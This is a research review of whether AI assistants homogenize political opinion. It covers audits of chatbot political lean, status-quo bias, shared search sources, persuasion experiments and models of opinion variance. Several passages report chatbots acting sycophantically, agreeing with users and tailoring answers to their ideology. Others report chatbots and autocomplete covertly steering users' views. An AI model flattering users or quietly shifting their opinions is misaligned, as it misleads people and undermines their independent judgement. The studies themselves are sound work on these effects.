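A response in UnHerd a week later criticized the method. Burn-Murdoch had calculated each user's new opinion by weighting the old opinion at 80% and the chatbot's answer at 20%. The experiments he cited for these weights had tested chatbots instructed to persuade people, and they did not show that ordinary answers move everyone a fifth of the way toward the chatbot's answer. The response also objected that one language model talking to another is a poor stand-in for a person, and that the analysis ignored sycophancy.

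The objection to the weights is right. Burn-Murdoch assumed the 20% pull, λ, and did not measure it, so the estimated movements don't show how far real people would move. The analysis is better evidence about where the answers lie, since they need only be less extreme than the user to nudge the user toward the center. The complaint about sycophancy is weaker, because Burn-Murdoch did test chatbots that knew the user's leanings.

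Swedish researchers reached a similar result without simulated users. They gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 issues from the 2026 election and compared about 148,000 texts with the parties' positions, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics and favored no single party. Grok differed clearly on migration, crime and gender. The models mostly argued for one side when a task told them to.

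Advice on how to vote looks less balanced. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* reports that Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested chatbots on questionnaires from Danish elections. The chatbots' own answers placed them at or left of the political center. The researchers then created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked the chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance far too often, and some never recommended the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice.

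The three favored parties are on the left, in the center and on the right, so users who followed this advice might stay about as far apart as before. But they would choose among fewer parties, so the effective number of positions would fall even if the variance did not.

### Convergence on experts and existing policy

"The center" can also mean expert consensus. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with a panel of leading economists on 885 propositions. The models usually took the same side as the panel's majority, but they did systematically worse where the economists were divided. Agreement with experts may therefore be good on settled questions but a poor guide on open ones.

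The main assistants also tend to favor whatever policy already exists. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes an experiment by Seth Wynes and colleagues at the University of Waterloo. They wrote two versions of each policy dilemma, with the same cost in both. In one dilemma, for example, the choice was either whether to introduce a rule that pauses wind turbines during bird migration or whether to keep an existing one. Six chatbots supported the plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering.

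This tendency could make opinions within a country more alike while preserving differences between countries, because a chatbot would defend the turbine rule where it exists and oppose it elsewhere. It could also preserve differences between individuals. The chatbots were about four times as likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, though the researchers call that result tentative.

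### When assistants share their sources

Miyazaki and Hall found that rival companies' assistants can converge because they read the same web pages. During Japan's 2026 lower house election, they put questions from 36,300 synthetic voter profiles to five OpenAI, Google and xAI models that could search the web. The profiles varied by gender, region and political views.

When a profile included left-wing views, all five models tended to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties held much the same positions. Opposing a change to the constitution raised the chance of that recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In March 2026, the researchers found the same pattern in four of the strongest models then available, including one from Anthropic.

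The study attributes the convergence to the search results. The Communist Party's website and newspaper are free to read, while major Japanese news outlets block the programs that AI companies use to collect pages. The models also often misclassified the party's newspaper as independent journalism. The search-results explanation fits the data, but the study did not test what would happen if the outlets lifted their blocks.

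Web access can therefore make assistants' answers more varied or more alike. In experiments by Wright and colleagues, it widened the range of claims, especially when the search results were varied. In Japan, a few accessible sources seem to have led several assistants to the same answer. Training an assistant to be strictly neutral would not necessarily prevent this.

### What makes answers differ

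In *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, Vivek (2026) reports large differences in how six chatbots handled political questions, with clearer partisan slants in some. In Japan, the models differed most when a profile included no political views. In those cases, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to recommend a party more than half the time, while three others recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party 41 to 50% of the time.

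Training choices can change a model's political lean. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) found that the open models they studied accepted left-leaning users' arguments more readily than right-leaning users', even when both defended the same position. Further training on a different set of political texts could largely remove this lean or reverse it. A company could therefore deliberately make its assistant an outlier. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, sees signs of this in Grok, whose owner, Elon Musk, has said he wants it closer to his own views.

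Sycophancy makes the same assistant give different answers to different users. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024), five early chatbots responded to 333 opinions adapted from tweets and agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. In the newer experiments by Elbouanani and colleagues, models also accepted more of a user's arguments as the conversation went on. Those researchers cite other work in which models matched their agreement and confidence to the user's apparent ideology in most conversations.

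This seems to contradict the finding that chatbots moderate extreme users, but both can be true. Suppose an assistant's answer falls between a common position c and the user's own position x:

a = (1 − s)c + sx

Here s is the degree of sycophancy. If a user is at 9 and the common position is 5, the answer is at 5 when s = 0. When s = 0.5 it is at 7, on the user's side but more moderate than the user. The pull toward the common position disappears only when s reaches 1, and above 1 the answer is more extreme than the user. At s = 0.5, the answers users receive are half as far apart as the users are, so their variance is a quarter as large.

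Sycophancy can also narrow what each person sees while widening the differences between people. According to research that Elbouanani and colleagues cite, telling a model what the user believes can reduce the range of perspectives in its answer. This resembles the filter bubbles people feared from social media.

None of these audits used accounts with months of saved conversations, so they didn't capture how an assistant's memory tailors its answers. The Swedish researchers tested models "in isolation", as one of them put it, and plan to study the effect of a user's history next. The answers regular users get are probably no more uniform than those in the audits.

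Language and country also matter. Questions about a Japanese election lead an assistant to Japanese sources, and a model may have learned about the same dispute from different texts in different languages. But the differences may be smaller than expected. Wright and colleagues compared the claims that models made in English about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English articles significantly better for five of the countries and the local-language articles significantly better for none. English-speaking users therefore mostly get the English-language account of other countries' history.

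### How much agreement is too much

Whether these similarities are excessive depends on the baseline, which is how similar the answers of unrelated models would be. Researchers call excessive similarity monoculture. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show that changing the baseline can make estimated monoculture almost disappear.

Two models can agree more often than their overall accuracy would predict simply because some questions are easier than others. Suppose each model answers 80% of a set of test questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the questions, so a match on 76% would suggest that they share something. But suppose both models always get the easier half of the questions right, and each gets 60% of the harder half right. Independent models would then match on all of the easy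 questions and on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the hard ones, which averages to the same 76%.

Jo and colleagues applied this correction to 72 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and to 451 models on about 12,000. The excess agreement shrank substantially and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

Correcting for question difficulty can also hide real monoculture, because analysts estimate difficulty from the same models' answers, and a mistake that all the models share makes the question look hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated. Their similarity showed up only after the researchers added other companies' models. The researchers also proved that any pattern of agreement can look like independence under some sufficiently flexible baseline. They recommend choosing baselines for theoretical reasons, testing several, and explaining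 any disagreement between them. Using this approach on the larger set of models, they concluded that some monoculture was real, because models from related developers clustered together.

Opinion questions have no answer key, and Jo and colleagues say a suitable baseline for free text is still unclear. For public opinion, a sensible baseline is whatever people would consult if they didn't use an assistant. That may be more varied than an assistant's answers, as with several search results, or less varied, as with one partisan television channel.

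The choice of models also matters because most audits count every model equally, while the public uses some much more than others. At October 2026 market shares, two randomly chosen visits go to the same assistant about 40% of the time (the HHI divided by 10,000). Suppose two answers have a similarity of 0.80 if they come from the same assistant and 0.75 if they come from different ones, figures in the range Jiang and colleagues measured. The average similarity is then 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.77. It would be 0.80 with a single company and about 0.75 with a great many small ones. On these figures, breaking up the market would barely make answers more varied. It would matter more on questions such as migration, where Grok's answers differ from the others, but Grok received only 1.9% of the visits.

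## What everyday answers do to the opinions of the people who ask

Similar answers make people's opinions more alike only if those opinions move toward the answers. In most experiments on this question, researchers told chatbots to change people's minds, so the results are a rough upper limit on the effect of ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income moved opinions 0.36 SD toward the chatbot's side, enough to take someone from the middle of the population to a position beyond about 64% of it.

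Assistants that only answer questions should usually have a smaller effect. Some researchers tested an assistant's default behaviour, which shows how it affects people now. Others gave the assistant a slant, which shows what might happen if its default leaned one way.

Nearly all of these researchers reported the average shift. To find out whether opinions also became more alike, they would need to compare the standard deviation of opinions among assistant users with that of a control group. If everyone moved a tenth of the way toward the same position, the standard deviation would fall by a tenth.

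Without a control group, finding that people who started furthest from the assistant's position moved the most doesn't show that the assistant changed their opinions. Suppose people's real opinions have a variance of 4 and each survey answer adds random error with a variance of 1. People who give extreme answers tend to have errors in that direction, so their next answers will, on average, be 20% closer to the mean even if they never used an assistant.

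### Summaries instead of Wikipedia or a search

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether summaries written by OpenAI's GPT-4o affect readers' opinions. Their 1,912 US participants read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Each person read either Wikipedia's account, a summary GPT-4o wrote with no political instructions, or a GPT-4o summary with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the accounts were factually accurate. The researchers then scored participants' views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

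| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | 0.13 SD more conservative |

The default summaries had half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. Their effect was too small to detect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, so we don't know which groups moved. The liberal summaries moved all three groups by nearly the same amount (0.18 to 0.21 points), so the average shifted but the groups stayed about as far apart. In a University of Washington study, Democrats and Republicans who made political decisions with a biased version of ChatGPT also both leaned in its direction. In the summary experiment, however, the conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives,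 which widens the gap between groups.

The overall spread of opinions can also be roughly estimated from the published figures. An effect in SDs is the difference in averages divided by the SD, so dividing the difference by the effect gives the SD. This is about 0.75 for readers of the liberal summaries and Wikipedia together, and about 0.85 for readers of the conservative summaries and Wikipedia together. Both comparisons include the same Wikipedia readers, so opinions probably varied more among readers of the conservative summaries than among readers of the liberal ones. This inference is shaky because the published figures have only two decimals.

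Shu and colleagues compared only averages in their article, but they posted their data, so anyone could compare the standard deviations. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 480 people, and a difference in standard deviation would have to be about 9% to be distinguishable from chance. A pull of 0.1 toward a common position would therefore be barely detectable. The experiment covered only two events and one model from 2024, although the researchers found that GPT-4o gave similar events a liberal framing too.

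Whether such a shift matters depends on what people would have read instead. In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, chatbots and search engines moved political views about equally far toward progressive statements. The estimated effect of doing research was 0.23, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed it by only 0.02 (plausible range −0.12 to 0.16).

However, chatbots and search can have the same effect on average opinion but different effects on its spread. Suppose every chatbot user moves 0.2 points toward the progressive side, while search users read different pages, so half move 0.6 points that way and half move 0.2 points the other way. Both groups move 0.2 points on average, but the chatbot users' opinions end up less varied than the search users', unless the search users' movements happen to cancel existing differences.

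Luettgau and colleagues looked for changes in extremism but counted only people who crossed the midpoint of the seven-point scale, so a move from 4 to 3 would count but a move from 7 to 5 would not. They asked each participant for opinions before and after the research, so they already have the data to test whether chatbot users' opinions converged more than search users' did.

In another trial with 1,711 people, researchers told GPT-4o either to support users' existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version changed beliefs more than the default GPT-4o did. Persuasion experiments have found large effects, perhaps because their participants were debating an issue, while participants in this trial were researching specific claims. Because search engines now show AI summaries, a repeat of the trial would partly compare one AI answer with another.

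In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and the rest had none. People who saw a summary had attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation further toward its side than people who saw none. Support for related policies changed clearly only when the summary stressed harms.

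People who read opposite summaries therefore ended up about half a standard deviation further apart than if they had read none. If a search engine showed some people one summary and others the opposite one, opinions would probably become more varied. If it showed everyone the same summary, the average would shift, but the spread would shrink only if people who disagreed with the summary moved further than those who already agreed. Xu and colleagues didn't report whether people who disagreed moved further. They found that summaries stressing benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the issue, and on people who trusted AI.

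### Talking through policy proposals

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) measured the spread of opinion before and after conversations with ordinary assistants. They assigned each of 4,088 people in the United States one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and one of twelve topics, which together covered 65 policy proposals. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, which the researchers had set up as a discussion partner. The rest, the control group, talked to it about travel. The policy conversations averaged ten minutes.

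People's answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for questions about US policy, and by 1.30 points for questions about rules for AI chatbots. These averages may overstate how much opinions changed, because they count movement in any direction, including random error. If each answer contained random error with an SD of about 0.83, two answers from the same person would differ by 0.94 points on average even if no one's opinion had changed.

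The average change on each proposal is better evidence that the conversations had an effect. Hewitt and colleagues compared these changes with those in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the AI conversations too. The researchers found no such relationship in the group that talked about travel.

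However, the effects on the spread of opinion differed.

| Change in points on a scale from 0 to 10 | Deliberative polls | AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| SD of opinions | down 0.13 | up 0.11 on US policy, up 0.10 on AI chatbots |
| Gap between average Democrat and average Republican | down 0.31 | up 0.03, indistinguishable from zero |

Opinions became slightly more varied after the AI conversations. The standard deviation rose by 0.11, which is less than 4% if it started at 3. The increase was statistically significant compared with the participants' own earlier answers but not quite compared with the control group (p = 0.07), so it may not be real. The gap between the parties hardly changed, so any extra variation was mostly among people in the same party. Hewitt and colleagues have published their data, so others could check this and count how many people held rare positions before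 and after.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a single conversation with an ordinary assistant doesn't make political opinions more alike. But one result supports part of the case for concern. The six models changed opinions in very similar ways, even though participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. If longer use did make opinions converge, switching to a rival assistant might not prevent it.

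Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that deliberative polls narrowed opinions because participants had to talk to people who disagreed with them, while an assistant may tell people what they want to hear. An experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) fits this explanation. Some participants reflected on a policy with an AI's help before discussing it in a group, and about 30% of them changed their rating, compared with 17% in the control group. When the groups then met, the distance between their most extreme members shrank in every condition, but most among people who had prepared with the AI. Much of the narrowing therefore came from talking to other people, and preparing with the AI seems to have made those conversations more effective. Distance between extremes is a crude measure, because one member who won't move can determine it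 for the whole group.

An assistant can also argue against the user's view. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who defended their own view while a chatbot argued the other side became less polarized in their opinions than people who had to argue against their own view. The difference was about 0.20 SD right after the task. The benefits of arguing against one's own view appeared only later, so a survey at the end of the session would have missed them.

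### When the assistant agrees with the user

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), talking to a chatbot did not push people further in the direction they already leaned, although many people expect a sycophantic assistant to do so. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to divide money between savings and an investment fund, or whether to support a policy that raised household incomes by $5,000 but caused 10% inflation. Each person first stated which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

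The ordinary version of the chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments favoring the user's side, but it still brought the two sides closer together. Their average choices were 1.03 SD apart without a chatbot, and the gap was 0.22 SD, or about a fifth, smaller after the chat. If the sides were equally large and the variation within each stayed the same, the variance of all choices would fall by about 10% and the SD by about 5%. The researchers reported the gap between the sides but not whether the variation within each side changed, which could be checked with their data.

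They also asked 249 researchers from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot told to make users feel confident in the side they already leaned toward. It favored the user's side in 77% of its arguments, and the gap between the two sides ended up about the same as with no chatbot. Sycophancy therefore works against convergence, but an ordinary amount did not cancel it. To see which version was closer to real products, the economists sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. All favored the user's side on average, by about as much as the ordinary version did.

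The economists think people moved closer together because the chatbot told them useful things. Choices on questions with a correct answer became 0.12 SD more accurate. The gap also shrank more when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments and stated more facts, and users seem to have discounted its flattery. Some of this convergence is therefore learning, although the effect was no weaker on questions of preference. The main caveat is that few people have party loyalties about how to invest $100, so the result may not carry over to abortion or immigration.

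Steve Rathje and colleagues tested political topics like these in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Participants reported their views and how certain they were, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one told to validate their beliefs or one told to challenge them (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). People in the first experiment discussed gun control with GPT-4o, and those in the second discussed abortion, immigration and universal healthcare with GPT-5 (PsyPost, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average*).

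In a study by Rathje and colleagues, chatbots that validated people's beliefs made their opinions more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. Conlon and Schwardmann report that the study's ordinary chatbots had no effect on political attitudes. On an issue that divides the public, a strongly sycophantic assistant would increase the variation in opinion by making both sides more extreme. Rathje and colleagues measured opinions beforehand, so their data would allow a direct comparison of standard deviations, which their summary of results lacks.

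People also preferred the validating chatbots to the challenging ones, and thought the validating ones were unbiased. That preference could give companies a reason to make assistants more sycophantic. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version slightly less useful than the ordinary one. Both findings could be right if people like some validation and today's assistants already provide enough.

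Facts seem to influence people more than flattery does. In Rathje's experiments, one-sided facts made opinions more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of arguments on the user's side predicted choices better than flattery or agreement did. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (August 2026) varied facts and flattery separately in an experiment. Participants used an AI search tool to learn about ranked-choice voting, an election system in which voters rank the candidates. The search results either favored or opposed the system, and the tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic.

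The slant of the information had a strong effect on attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by both. This suggests that shared sources may homogenize opinion more than a shared tone does, particularly on little-known subjects. The experiment showed some people favorable results and others unfavorable ones, which would normally spread their opinions apart. A test of convergence would compare the standard deviation of opinions among people who all saw the same slant with that among people who saw none.

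In this experiment, people with more trust in AI were less susceptible to slanted information. Xu and colleagues found the opposite for AI summaries that stressed benefits, so it's unclear whether people who trust AI more are easier to influence.

An assistant can also change how firmly people hold an opinion. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people discussed housing, immigration, the economy and other issues with GPT-4, which was instructed to strengthen or weaken their views. A control group had a non-political conversation. People became less confident in their views when GPT-4 tried to weaken them, but no more confident when it tried to strengthen them. This conflicts with Rathje's results on certainty. The two experiments used different models and instructions, either of which could explain the conflict.

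If everyone kept their opinion but became less sure of it, the spread of opinion would not change. Less confident people might be easier to persuade in later conversations. The experiment had two waves, so if participants rated their positions in both, the researchers could check whether those ratings also drew closer together.

### Writing with an assistant

People also use assistants to write about political subjects, and this can change what they think. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied this effect in two experiments with 2,582 people (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Participants wrote a short essay while an AI model suggested the next few words, which they could accept by pressing a key. The researchers programmed the suggestions to favor one side.

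In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in schools. Those who got AI suggestions in favor of the tests moved nearly half a point toward that view on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect, so the shift seems to have come partly from writing with the AI. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or the suggestions may have kept one side's arguments in their minds.

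The second experiment involved 1,097 people and four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers asked for participants' opinions weeks before the writing task so they could track how far each person's opinion moved. Opinions again moved toward the AI's side, but the control group's did not. Telling people about the bias before or after the task made no difference.

The study's abstract reports that attitudes "converged toward the AI's position" (beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*). This describes the average attitude, not how widely attitudes varied. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* likewise warns that a population's position could shift if many people use one biased model. The second experiment's before-and-after opinions could show whether people who started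 further from the AI's position moved further than the control group would lead us to expect. If they did, the shared slant would be narrowing the range of opinion as well as shifting its average.

Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them and thought its suggestions were balanced. Surveys that ask users whether AI has changed their minds may therefore miss much of the effect. In the British survey by Luettgau and colleagues, 47% said chatbots had influenced their perspective. That figure could be an undercount, or it could include people who merely learned something.

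Heavy use of a writing assistant can also make opinions look more alike than they are. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on an AI model than among those who had none. The comparison involved only about 70 people, and those who chose to rely on the model may have cared less about the question. Even if the writers all kept their original opinions, their readers would see less disagreement than there was. If people judge what is normal to think from what others write, this could influence opinion too, including among people who never use an assistant.

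### Paid participants and assigned questions

These experiments differ from ordinary use in several ways, some of which would make the measured effects too large and others too small. Researchers chose the topics and often paid people to discuss them for a minimum time, whereas politics comes up much less in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of a week of US conversations with Claude in September 2026, in which 0.51% were about elections or voting and about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues in general. The experiments measure the effect of having a political conversation, so their results overstate the effect on the average user.

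Many experiments also used topics that most people had barely thought about, such as a strike in 1919 or a rarely used voting system. People usually change their opinions more on subjects they know little about. People who choose to ask an assistant about politics are probably more interested in it than most, and interested people are harder to persuade.

Other differences could make the experiments understate the effect. Paid participants may care less about the answer than people who chose to ask. Real users may also trust their own assistant more than an unfamiliar test chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less, which suggests the effect on regular users could be larger.

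Who takes part in an experiment also affects how well it measures the spread of opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann matched their online panel sample to the US population on gender, race and age, but 59% of participants had a college degree, compared with 34% of US adults. An experiment that leaves out people with unusual views can estimate the average shift well and still miss most of what happens at the extremes.

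### How long the shifts last

Researchers have mostly measured how long opinion changes last after conversations in which a chatbot tried to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Velez and colleagues had a chatbot describe social media favorably to some participants and in a balanced way to others. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.168 SD at first and 0.101 SD three weeks later, so about 60% of the difference remained. If such effects fade at a constant rate, half of what is left disappears every three to four weeks.

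Little of the persuasive effect remains over longer periods. In a September 2026 follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the AI had kept 14% of its effect, and detected no remaining effect of the human persuaders. The paper also tested requests for charitable donations and found no lasting effect of either the AI or professional fundraisers about four and a half months later. GPT-4 weakened people's confidence for up to 21 days, the longest interval in the GPT-4 experiment.

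None of these figures come from an assistant that was simply answering questions. Shu, Hewitt, Xu, and Conlon and Schwardmann all measured opinions within the same session, and the writing experiments measured only short-term effects. A shift from learning a fact might last longer than one from a persuasive argument, because the person can remember the fact and reuse it, but it might also fade sooner if the person barely noticed the fact.

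Regular use could make up for the fading. One of the researchers behind the Wikipedia comparison said that the effects "are modest but could compound" for frequent users (AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*). If half of a shift fades each month and an assistant gives the same nudge every month, the total approaches twice the effect of one nudge. With a weekly nudge, it approaches about six times that effect. This assumes that each nudge works as well as the last, but people who have moved closer to the assistant's position have less distance left to move. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot occasionally slipped in arguments, the effect did not clearly grow over time.

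## From individual shifts to the spread of opinion in a population

If every user of an assistant moves slightly toward its answers, public opinion may narrow noticeably or hardly at all, depending on how many people use assistants, how fast the shifts fade, whether everyone gets the same answer, and what users pass on to others. A simple model shows how much each factor matters.

### The basic model

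Suppose that a share p of the population uses an assistant whose answers are at position m. Users and non-users start with the same average opinion μ and the same variance V. A user who began at x ends up at

(1 − λ)x + λm

where λ is the pull. The distance between any two users shrinks by the factor 1 − λ, so the variance among users becomes (1 − λ)²V. Their average moves from μ to μ + λ(m − μ), while non-users stay where they were. Treating users and non-users as two groups, the formula for within-group and between-group variance gives the new variance of the whole population:

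V′ = (1 − p)V + p(1 − λ)²V + p(1 − p)λ²(m − μ)²

The first two terms are the variance within the two groups. The third is the gap that opens between them because only users have moved.

For example, if 40% of people use the assistant, λ is 0.05, and the assistant's position equals the average opinion (m = μ), the variance becomes 0.6V + 0.4 × 0.9025V = 0.961V, a fall of 3.9%. The SD falls by about 2%, for instance from 2 points to 1.96. The table shows the fall in SD for other values.

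| Share of people who use the assistant | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 40% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 4.0% | 7.9% | 15.6% |

Nobody has a good estimate of λ for ordinary political use. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a few minutes with a chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap between two sides, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.2. Hewitt and colleagues found no convergence after conversations about policy, so λ there was zero or slightly negative. A value of 0.05 is a guess between the two.

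The assistant's position has little effect on the spread of opinion. If m is far from μ, the users' average shifts and the third term grows, but that term is multiplied by λ², which is so small that the growth rarely matters. With p = 0.4 and λ = 0.05, the total variance would rise only if the assistant were more than eight SDs from the average opinion, and no position on an ordinary survey scale is that far away. Even an openly partisan assistant would therefore make people's opinions more alike while moving the average toward its position.

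This result depends on users and non-users starting with similar opinions. Suppose instead that users average 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, non-users average 4, both groups have a variance of 2, and the assistant is at 10. With the same p and λ, the total variance rises by 2%, because the assistant pulls users further from everyone else. Regular Fox News viewers were in a somewhat similar position.

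People at both political extremes, by contrast, are overrepresented among those who get news from chatbots, so the same pull reduces variance more. If users' variance were a quarter larger than the population's and their average were the same, variance in the example would fall by 4.9% instead of 3.9%.

### Shifts that fade

The basic model describes one round of influence that never wears off. Suppose instead that in each period users move a fraction λ of the way toward the assistant and also drift a fraction d of the way back toward their starting view x₀. They settle where the two movements cancel:

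x* = (d x₀ + λm) / (d + λ)

The users' long-run variance is therefore the original variance multiplied by (d/(λ + d))².

Persuasion experiments suggest that about half of a shift disappears in a month, so let d be 0.5 per month. If people consult the assistant about a political question once a month with λ = 0.05, they end up one-eleventh of the way toward its position. The variance of opinion among users falls by 17%, and if 40% of people use the assistant, the population's variance falls by about 7%. If they consult it once a year, the average monthly pull is about 0.004 and the population's variance falls by only 0.7%.

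The long-run effect depends only on the ratio of the pull, λ, to the rate of fading, d, so halving the rate of fading has the same effect as doubling the pull. If nothing fades, all users eventually reach the assistant's position, however weak the pull. Predicting long-run effects therefore requires measuring how long shifts last as precisely as how large they are.

Another assumption in the model is that people drift back toward their own earlier views. If they instead drift toward their friends' current views, and those have shifted too, more of the shift lasts.

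### Flattery and rival assistants

Sycophancy weakens the pull. If an assistant with degree of sycophancy s answers at (1 − s)m + sx, the user moves by λ(1 − s)(m − x), so the effective pull is λ(1 − s).

If s is above 1, the assistant moves users away from m instead of toward it. With λ = 0.05 and s = 1.5, each user's distance from m grows by 2.5%. The variance among users rises by about 5%, and the population's variance by about 2% if 40% of people use the assistant. The chatbots that Rathje and colleagues told to validate people's beliefs behaved as if s were above 1, while the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment behaved as if it were below 1.

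Several assistants with different politics might also be expected to keep opinion varied. Let the positions of the assistants that people use have the same average as users' opinions and a variance of τ², and let r be the correlation between a user's opinion and the position of the assistant they use. The variance among users becomes

(1 − λ)²V + λ²τ² + 2λ(1 − λ)r τ√V

Suppose the assistants' opinions vary as much as the public's, so τ² = V, and λ is 0.05. If people choose an assistant for reasons unrelated to politics, r is zero and the variance of users' opinions falls by 9.5%. With a single assistant it would fall by 9.75%, so the variety among assistants makes almost no difference here. If r is 0.5, the variance falls by 4.75%, and if every user has an assistant with exactly their own opinion, it doesn't fall at all.

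Competition between AI companies therefore protects the variety of opinion only if people choose assistants that match their politics. Similar sorting made cable news divisive, and it would keep total variance high by keeping the political camps apart. At present the main assistants are too similar for much sorting, and Grok, the clearest exception, receives few visits.

One assistant could in principle offer as much variety as many assistants. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that, in hiring, a single system that pools many different algorithms can perform at least as well as the separate algorithms. For an assistant, this would mean presenting the range of views that competing assistants would together offer.

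### When people influence one another

In the basic model, users don't talk to each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) studies a social network where they do, and AI edits some of what they write.

The researchers first tested whether AI editing changes the opinion in a text. They had nine language models from five families rewrite human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics, instructing them to preserve the writer's meaning. The rewritten posts still leaned in particular directions, for example toward gun control and feminism and against atheism. Models from different companies leaned in largely similar ways, which the researchers think may reflect overlapping training data.

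Their network model builds on a standard one from sociology. Each person's opinion is a weighted average of their starting view, with weight θ, and the opinions their contacts seem to hold, with weight 1 − θ. The researchers call θ stubbornness, and it plays the same role as fading in the earlier model. They add an AI system that moves every opinion a fraction e of the way toward a point ν before others see it. This has the same effect as giving everyone an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion is always ν.

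One round of editing moves the average visible opinion by e(ν − μ). But people who have read edited posts write slightly different posts of their own, which the AI edits again. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence in the network is balanced, the eventual shift in average opinion is the effect of one round multiplied by

(1 − θ) / (θ + (1 − θ)e)

Suppose opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), the average is 0.4, ν is 0.6, and e is 0.1. One round moves the average visible opinion by 0.02. With θ = 0.3, the multiplier is 1.9, and the public's average opinion eventually moves by 0.038. With θ = 0.1, the multiplier is 4.7, and it moves by 0.095, nearly half the distance to ν.

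Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million links. In the simulation, a Google model edited the posts of 60% of users, based on the changes it had made to human-written posts about abortion. The average opinion eventually moved by up to 8.9 times the initial bias. The shift was largest when the public was almost evenly split and the AI favored the smaller side.

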